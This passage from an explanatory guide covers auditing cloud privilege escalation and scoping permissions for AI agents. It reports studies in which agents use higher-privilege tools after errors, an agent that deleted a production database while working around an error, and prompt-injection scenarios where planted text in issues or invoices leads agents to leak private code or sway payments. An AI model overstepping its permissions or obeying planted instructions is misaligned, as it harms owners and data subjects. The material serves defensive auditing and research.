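Each entry also lists what else has to be true for the path to work. Suppose a program can change the code of every AWS Lambda function in an account. If the account has no functions, there is no code to change. If the functions have no role, the program can change their code but gains no AWS permissions. Even if a function has an administrator's role, something has to run it after the change. An auditor who finds `lambda:UpdateFunctionCode` should therefore check the functions and their roles before rating it, and review the rating whenever somebody adds a function.

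The catalogue records which open-source tools detect each path. At its launch, 27 of the 65 paths were not detected by any of the tools that Datadog Security Labs evaluated.

### Five scanners and 57 paths

haitmg.pl's *5 AWS IAM Privesc Scanners vs 57 Paths* (April 2026) tested five free scanners on 57 privilege escalation paths set up in a fresh AWS account. The weakest scanner reported 7% of the paths and the strongest reported 93%.

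The author also wrote cloud-audit, the scanner that ranked first. Its catalogue supplied 25 of the 57 paths, and the author discloses both facts at the top of the article. Prowler did best on the other 32, which come from a public set of deliberately weak configurations by the security company Bishop Fox.

| Scanner | All 57 paths | The 32 from Bishop Fox | The 25 from cloud-audit |
|---|---|---|---|
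| cloud-audit | 53 (93%) | 28 (88%) | 25 |
| Prowler | 37 (65%) | 31 (97%) | 6 |
| Cloudsplaining | 20 (35%) | 20 (63%) | 0 |
| PMapper | 19 (33%) | 14 (44%) | 5 |
| CloudFox | 4 (7%) | 1 (3%) | 3 |

The 32 paths are a fairer test for comparing these tools, but they probably overstate how well all of them perform. Most of the paths have been public since 2021 or earlier, so the tools' developers have had years to add them. Prowler's drop from 31 of 32 to 6 of 25 is what you would expect if it covers the old paths well and the newer ones poorly, although a competitor chose the newer ones.

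The 7% also reflects less badly on CloudFox than it seems to, because CloudFox is a reconnaissance tool that lists roles and resources for a human tester to examine. The author calls its inclusion a "category mismatch".

Some of the misses occur because the tools define a path differently. Bishop Fox's set includes an identity that can attach a policy to a role but can't assume that role. Prowler reports this case, while cloud-audit omits it because the identity can't use the role it has changed. PMapper looks only for routes to administrator access, so it doesn't report permission to turn off someone's multi-factor authentication. Either definition can be reasonable, but an auditor needs to know which one a tool uses before interpreting an empty result.

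A clean report therefore means that one version of a tool found none of the patterns it looks for. An account could have had any of 37 working paths from this test and still passed Cloudsplaining. Running several tools helps, as Prowler and PMapper together found all 32 Bishop Fox paths, but PMapper has had no release since January 2022 and needs an old version of Python. On the full set, the four scanners other than cloud-audit all missed the same 15 paths.

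The list of known privilege escalation paths also keeps growing. *Discovering New AWS Privilege Escalation Paths with an AI-Driven Workflow* (Art, 2026) reports more than a dozen new ones, found with the help of language models and confirmed by automated tests. A scanner released before then is unlikely to have rules for most of them. It makes sense to record the scanner's version with every clean result, and to search the inventory separately for identities that hold the permissions in the current catalogue.

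### What a fair benchmark would need

Someone whose own scanner isn't being compared should choose the paths. *SkyEye* has the same problem as haitmg.pl's comparison, because Nguyen, Ho and To (2025) compare their own framework with six others on 22 scenarios that they proposed themselves. Some paths should also stay secret until after the test, so that developers can't add a rule for each one.

The April comparison also didn't measure false positives, so a scanner that flagged every identity in the account would have scored 100%. A fair test would include harmless cases that look dangerous, such as a role with `iam:*` and a strict boundary, or permission to change Lambda code in an account with no functions. It would also show which tools consider boundaries and organisation-wide limits. SpecterOps says its paid AWS product, released in July 2026, combines all of these policy types and keeps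 false positives "near zero", but its announcement gives no test results.

The scoring also needs rules so that a detection counts only if the report identifies the right identity and the route it could take. Prowler reports that a policy allows escalation but not who holds the policy, whereas cloud-audit names the method and its severity, yet both get the same "yes" in the comparison. Automatic name matching at first credited CloudFox with 36 paths instead of four, because the names of the test roles appeared in its lists.

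Much of the material for a better test now exists. Datadog Security Labs' *Pathfinding Labs* (2026) offers more than 100 vulnerable AWS environments, each with a known attack path, and some paths have several steps or cross between accounts. Scripts carry out the attacks, which proves that the paths work. Datadog sells cloud security software too, so it isn't neutral, but anyone can inspect the environments and run them. cloud-audit's author has promised to repeat the comparison on the 65 paths in Datadog's catalogue, and to publish the result even if cloud-audit does badly.

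An auditor doesn't have to wait for that. In an afternoon, they can set up a few of these environments in an isolated test account, never in production, and run the company's own scanner on them. If the scanner misses a path there, its clean report on the production account doesn't rule that path out, and the auditor has to look for it by hand.

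## Can a fixed set of permissions suit an agent whose tasks change?

The checks so far, on all three clouds, assume that an identity needs roughly the same permissions from one audit to the next. That assumption works for the mail counter, which does the same job every night, and even its January report follows a schedule. But the permissions an AI agent needs depend on its current task, which can change several times an hour.

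Suppose a developer uses a coding agent with two GitHub repositories. A is a public project where anybody can post an issue, and B is a private library. One morning the developer gives the agent three tasks:

| Permission | Summarise A's open issues | Fix A's failing build | Move a function from B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read issues in A | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Read code in A | Not needed | Needed | Needed |
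| Change code in A | Not needed | Needed | Needed |
| Read code in B | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |

No permission appears in all three columns. If the agent always holds all four, on average half of them are unused. The excess is largest during the summary, which is also when the agent reads text a stranger may have written. An instruction planted in that text could make the agent copy B's private code into A. If the developer removes the agent's access to B to prevent this, the third task fails.

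A common compromise is to give the agent few permissions and have it ask its user for more. Parkinson and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Many of those approvals were presumably correct, but people who approve nearly everything may not notice a request they should refuse.

### Agents that choose the stronger tool

Excess permissions would matter less if agents didn't use them. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested this with 11 language models in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario has one task and six tools, any of which can complete the task alone. Three of the tools have lower privileges and three have higher ones. In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager. It can use the HR system's normal update or write directly to the employee database, which skips the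 usual validation.

The agent had up to five turns. The lower-privilege tools returned temporary errors unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection. The researchers counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a higher-privilege tool before trying all the lower-privilege ones. Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios.

For most models, errors seem to be the main cause of that result, rather than a general preference for powerful tools. GPT-5.2 chose a stronger tool immediately in only five scenarios, but did so in 13 scenarios after one failure and in 35 after two. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran the scenarios in October on eight models. Without errors, two of the smaller models used a stronger tool in 8% and 6% of scenarios. With errors, they did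 so prematurely in 57% and 63%. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database had also run into an error and was looking for a way around it.

The exact rates aren't very stable. DeepSeek-v3.2's rate fell from 31.8% in the original study to 18.6% in the rerun, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 55.9% to 12.9%. Neither study covers the newest models. In the rerun, for example, the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 but used the newer Sonnet 5.5 to label the tools. A company can learn more about its own agent by making a narrow tool fail in a test environment and watching what the agent does next.

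General safety training may not reduce over-privileged choices. Yang and colleagues tested a method that teaches models to refuse harmful requests. One model's score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at privilege worked better, reducing the rate for Qwen3-8B from 64.9% to 27.0%.

This behaviour also makes logs a worse guide to what an agent needs. If the HR tool times out and the agent writes to the database instead, its database permission will look necessary.

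### Keeping standing permissions small

The best argument for fixed permissions is that an auditor can list them, rate them and trace the access they lead to in advance, as in the earlier sections. A message to the agent also can't expand them, and no extra service has to choose the right permissions before each task.

If an agent's work falls into a few types, the company can also split the agent by type of work. The coding agent could become three agents, one to read issues, one to fix builds and one to move code, each with its own identity and permissions. Microsoft's *least privilege for ai agents identity access and tool binding* (2026) recommends a dedicated identity for each agent, with a named owner, an explicit purpose and roles based on its tasks.

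Splitting work between agents with separate permissions works less well for a general assistant, because nobody can list its tasks in advance. It also achieves little if an agent that reads issues can pass instructions to one that moves code.

Temporary activation is a compromise between fixed and changing permissions. In November, Microsoft (2026) announced a preview that extends Privileged Identity Management (PIM) to AI agents and application roles. An agent can then have a fixed set of eligible roles but hold each one only temporarily. Auditors of tenants that use the preview should list agents' eligible roles as well as people's.

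### Permissions computed for each task

A system can go further and work out the permissions from the task. The strongest argument for this is that an agent can't misuse access it doesn't have, however cleverly an attacker words an instruction. During the issue summary, the coding agent would have no access to B and nothing private to leak.

Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested a design that grants a permission only if it passes three checks:

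- The agent's department may use the permission at all.
- A classifier, which is a model that reads the task description, predicts that the task needs it.
- It doesn't complete a combination that company policy forbids.

The data came from an invented company with six departments and 15 permissions. Noyan used 500 labelled tasks for training and 100 for testing, and compared a small model that a company can run itself, RoBERTa-large, with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Each can be stricter or looser about what it grants:

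| Classifier and setting | Tasks denied a permission they needed | Precision of grants |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, strictest | 27% | 0.94 |
| RoBERTa-large, main setting | 21% | 0.90 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, main setting | 11% | 0.84 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, loosest | 10% | 0.70 |

Precision is the share of granted permissions that the task needed, averaged over the types of permission. Before the experiment, Noyan set two conditions for practical use: fewer than 10% of tasks could be denied a permission, and precision had to be at least 0.90. None of the settings met both. With only 100 test tasks, the true rates could be several points higher or lower.

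In the paper, the department limits and the classifier together removed 84.4% of the exposure, compared with 27.9% for the department limits alone. Exposure is the sum of the permissions an agent holds, each weighted from 1 to 3 by risk. An agent with all 15 permissions scores 31, so a reduction of 84.4% leaves it with about 5.

But wrongly denied permissions also raise the score on this measure, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. Noyan didn't run any attacks, so the measure doesn't show how many the design would stop. The 27.9% also describes limits for whole departments, and a set of permissions chosen carefully for one agent could do much better.

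Noyan did not time the two models side by side, but cites published benchmarks that suggest Haiku takes 0.6 to 1.0 seconds to begin its answer and a model like RoBERTa-large takes tens to several hundred milliseconds. Either delay would be tolerable for most tasks. Waiting for a person to correct a wrong denial would usually take much longer, and at the main settings this would happen in one task in nine or one in five.

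The classifier is also a new target. If an attacker can influence the task description, the classifier will grant the permissions that the false description requires. The other two checks still apply, but without the classifier, the ban on combinations reduced the exposure of three departments by only 11.5% to 13.6% and blocked between 6% and 31% of their legitimate tasks.

A safer first use is to run the classifier without enforcing its decisions. The auditor can then compare the classifier's estimate of the permissions each task needs with those the agent holds.

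### Microsoft's Dynamic Permissions

Microsoft is moving in the same direction with Entra Dynamic Permissions, which it announced in October in *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (Abdo, 2026). According to the summary of the announcement in *How Microsoft Entra Dynamic Permissions preview works* (Bradley, 2026), an agent starts with no permissions or the bare minimum, then receives what an approved task requires for as long as the task lasts. Company-wide policies can stop an agent from gaining access that its user doesn't have, and a person can approve higher-impact actions.

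Two related features respond to an agent's behaviour. Dynamic Agent Risk assesses how that behaviour changes, and Dynamic Conditional Access can restrict the agent's access or require approval.

The preview that Bradley found in the Entra admin centre on 17 November is more modest. An administrator chooses a catalogue (a collection of resources) and turns on "permission remediation" to find and correct excessive permissions in it. A detections page lists the affected identities, the resources and the type of risk. Bradley points out that these pages alone don't show the whole process Microsoft announced. So far, they look more like a tool for auditing standing permissions than a system that issues temporary ones.

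The preview's coverage is also limited. In Bradley's developer tenant, a group that can hold directory roles showed "Not applicable", and some applications showed "Unable to check". The auditor therefore has to check the status of each resource before concluding from an empty detections page that a catalogue has no excessive permissions.

The preview also lets administrators name pairs of roles that no identity may hold together, such as the roles for creating invoices and approving payments. They import these rules from a file of up to 1,000 rows. An auditor should save a copy of each import, because updating a rule replaces its resource, roles and enabled setting.

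### Agents that weigh privilege themselves

Neither fixed nor temporary permissions affect how an agent chooses among the tools it has at a given moment. One way to influence that choice is to tell the agent how powerful each tool is. In the October rerun, Parkinson and colleagues added a short label to every tool description, such as "Privilege: administer, cost 8/10". They also tried a general instruction to use the least privilege and to retry a failed tool before choosing a stronger one. The table shows how often the five larger models finished the task without any high-privilege tool:

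| Model | No guidance | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 19% | 22% | 40% | 51% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6% | 14% | 20% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 4% | 6% | 19% | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51% | 52% | 69% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 15% | 30% | 20% |

Labels alone mostly changed the order in which the models tried the tools. Qwen3.5-397B used a stronger tool prematurely in 38% of scenarios without guidance and in 19% with labels. But in most of the scenarios that account for this drop, it still used a strong tool after trying each weak one once and getting three errors. Every weak tool would have worked on a second attempt. The benchmark is a little harsh, since in real work a tool that has just failed may well fail again.

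Claude's low figures have another cause. It usually tried each weak tool once, then stopped and reported the problem, so it finished only 20% of tasks without guidance. Stopping too early is often the better mistake when an agent has access to a production database.

Labels and instructions add almost no overhead, and the labels worked fairly well even when 30% of the costs on them were random. But neither stops an agent from using a dangerous tool. An attacker who can edit the labels could give such a tool a low cost, so the labels have to come from a source the agent can't change.

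The labels are one part of a larger proposal by Parkinson and colleagues called "elastic least privilege", which adds enforcement. An agent starts with a small set of permissions and borrows others for a limited time. Borrowing uses up a budget, which refills slowly. While the agent holds extra permissions, it pays:

```
cost per minute = s × (sum of h × w for each extra permission)
s = 1 / (1 − φ)
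```

Here w is the power of a permission, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The factor h starts at 1 and grows with repeated requests. The value φ is the share of a forbidden combination that the session already contains. The combination in the example is close to Willison's three conditions: untrusted text, private data, and a way to change or send something outside. The value of s is 1.5 when one of the three is present and 3 when two are. The system always refuses the third.

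In their example, an agent that has read public issues has to fix a build in a public repository. Reading the code is charged at 1.5 units a minute. Adding write access brings in a second part of the combination, which raises the rate to 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute, or 14 with a small surcharge for repeated requests. The more careful plan, six minutes of reading followed by six minutes with both permissions, used 93 units in total. Requesting both at the start for 20 minutes would have used 240.

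They also simulate an attack in which a planted instruction makes the agent collect private repositories and try to publish them. The rising price stops it at eight repositories, and the budget runs out about 18 minutes after the first request. By then the agent could have read all eight, but the fixed ban on the combination prevents the leak by blocking publication.

This simulation uses numbers chosen to illustrate the idea, so it doesn't measure how often the design would stop real attacks or refuse legitimate work. The design would certainly refuse some legitimate work. For example, the developer's third task, moving private code into a public project, is the forbidden combination if the agent has also read public issues. The owner would then have to approve an exception or arrange a safe hand-over between two sessions.

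### Agents that approve or trigger the acts of others

All these approaches set limits for one agent at a time. Parisel (2026) argues in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* that this misses two kinds of power. An agent that has no access to sensitive data may still be able to approve somebody else's access. Agents can also combine their permissions when one writes what another reads.

Suppose one agent enters suppliers' invoices and another approves payments. This arrangement satisfies a rule against one agent holding both roles. But the approving agent reads the text that the first one writes, so a supplier who plants an instruction in an invoice might influence both steps.

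Parisel proposes reviewing "autonomy", meaning what an agent could bring about through the other agents it can influence. The method draws a link from one agent to another if the first can write to a resource that the second reads, or if the two can exchange messages. It keeps the link only if their permissions are far enough apart in the company's hierarchy. The distance between two resources is:

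```
d = F / 2^(2D + 1)
```

D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and F ranges from 1 to 2 depending on their sensitivity. If two resources share only the company as a whole, D is 0 and the distance is between 0.5 and 1. If they belong to the same department, D is at least 1 and the distance is at most 0.25. A threshold of 0.3 therefore keeps links between departments and drops links within a department.

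The argument is sound, but the distance measure can miss important links. If the invoice agent and the payment agent both use only finance department resources, a threshold of 0.3 drops the link between them. A much lower threshold keeps it, along with many harmless links. Parisel also says that a link shows possible exposure but doesn't prove that one agent can command another.

An auditor can use the idea without the formula by adding two kinds of link to the earlier graph of control links, "can approve requests from" and "writes text that is read by". These should stay separate from the links that give full control, because an agent may ignore what it reads. The auditor can then look for any agent that could be persuaded to approve a request, and ask for a person or a fixed rule at that step.

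### Auditing grants that last minutes

Short grants rarely appear in an inventory. If an agent has write access for six minutes a day, a snapshot taken at a random time has a 0.4% chance of showing it. The auditor therefore has to examine the rules for issuing grants and the record of grants issued.

The auditor should first examine the system that issues the permissions. It must be able to grant everything any agent might need, so its own identity may belong in Tier 0. The auditor should find out who can change its limits, its list of forbidden combinations and its classifier. Noyan warns that if the classifier runs on an outside provider's model, the provider can update that model and shift the balance between granting and denying without the company's knowledge.

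The auditor can detect such changes by running the same test tasks, some with planted instructions, before each review and comparing the permissions that the system grants. The results also show how often the system denies a permission that a task needs, which matters because people who meet too many denials will ask for a broad permanent grant.

The record should link every grant to the task, the person who requested it, the rule that allowed it, its start and end times, and the calls the agent made. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, add that the person should be able to challenge an action afterwards. Their review of 89 sources found few documented deployments where people can reliably trace, limit and contest what agents do. They also identified the lack of limits on combined actions as a major gap. For example, an agent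 with permission to read any one customer's record might be able to read 50,000 of them in turn. The auditor can at least look for this by adding up the calls in the record.

A ten-minute grant may work for much longer because of the token lifetimes and delays described earlier, so it's also worth testing whether grants end on time. The auditor can send a harmless request after the recorded end and see whether the service refuses it.

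Owners can also use the record to improve an agent's permanent permissions. Parkinson and colleagues suggest that the owner consider making a permission permanent if the agent keeps borrowing it, and consider removing permanent permissions that nobody uses. But frequent borrowing is weak evidence of need, since agents often use strong tools when weaker ones would do. Before making a permission permanent, the owner should check whether the agent borrowed it because its tasks required it or because a narrower tool kept failing.
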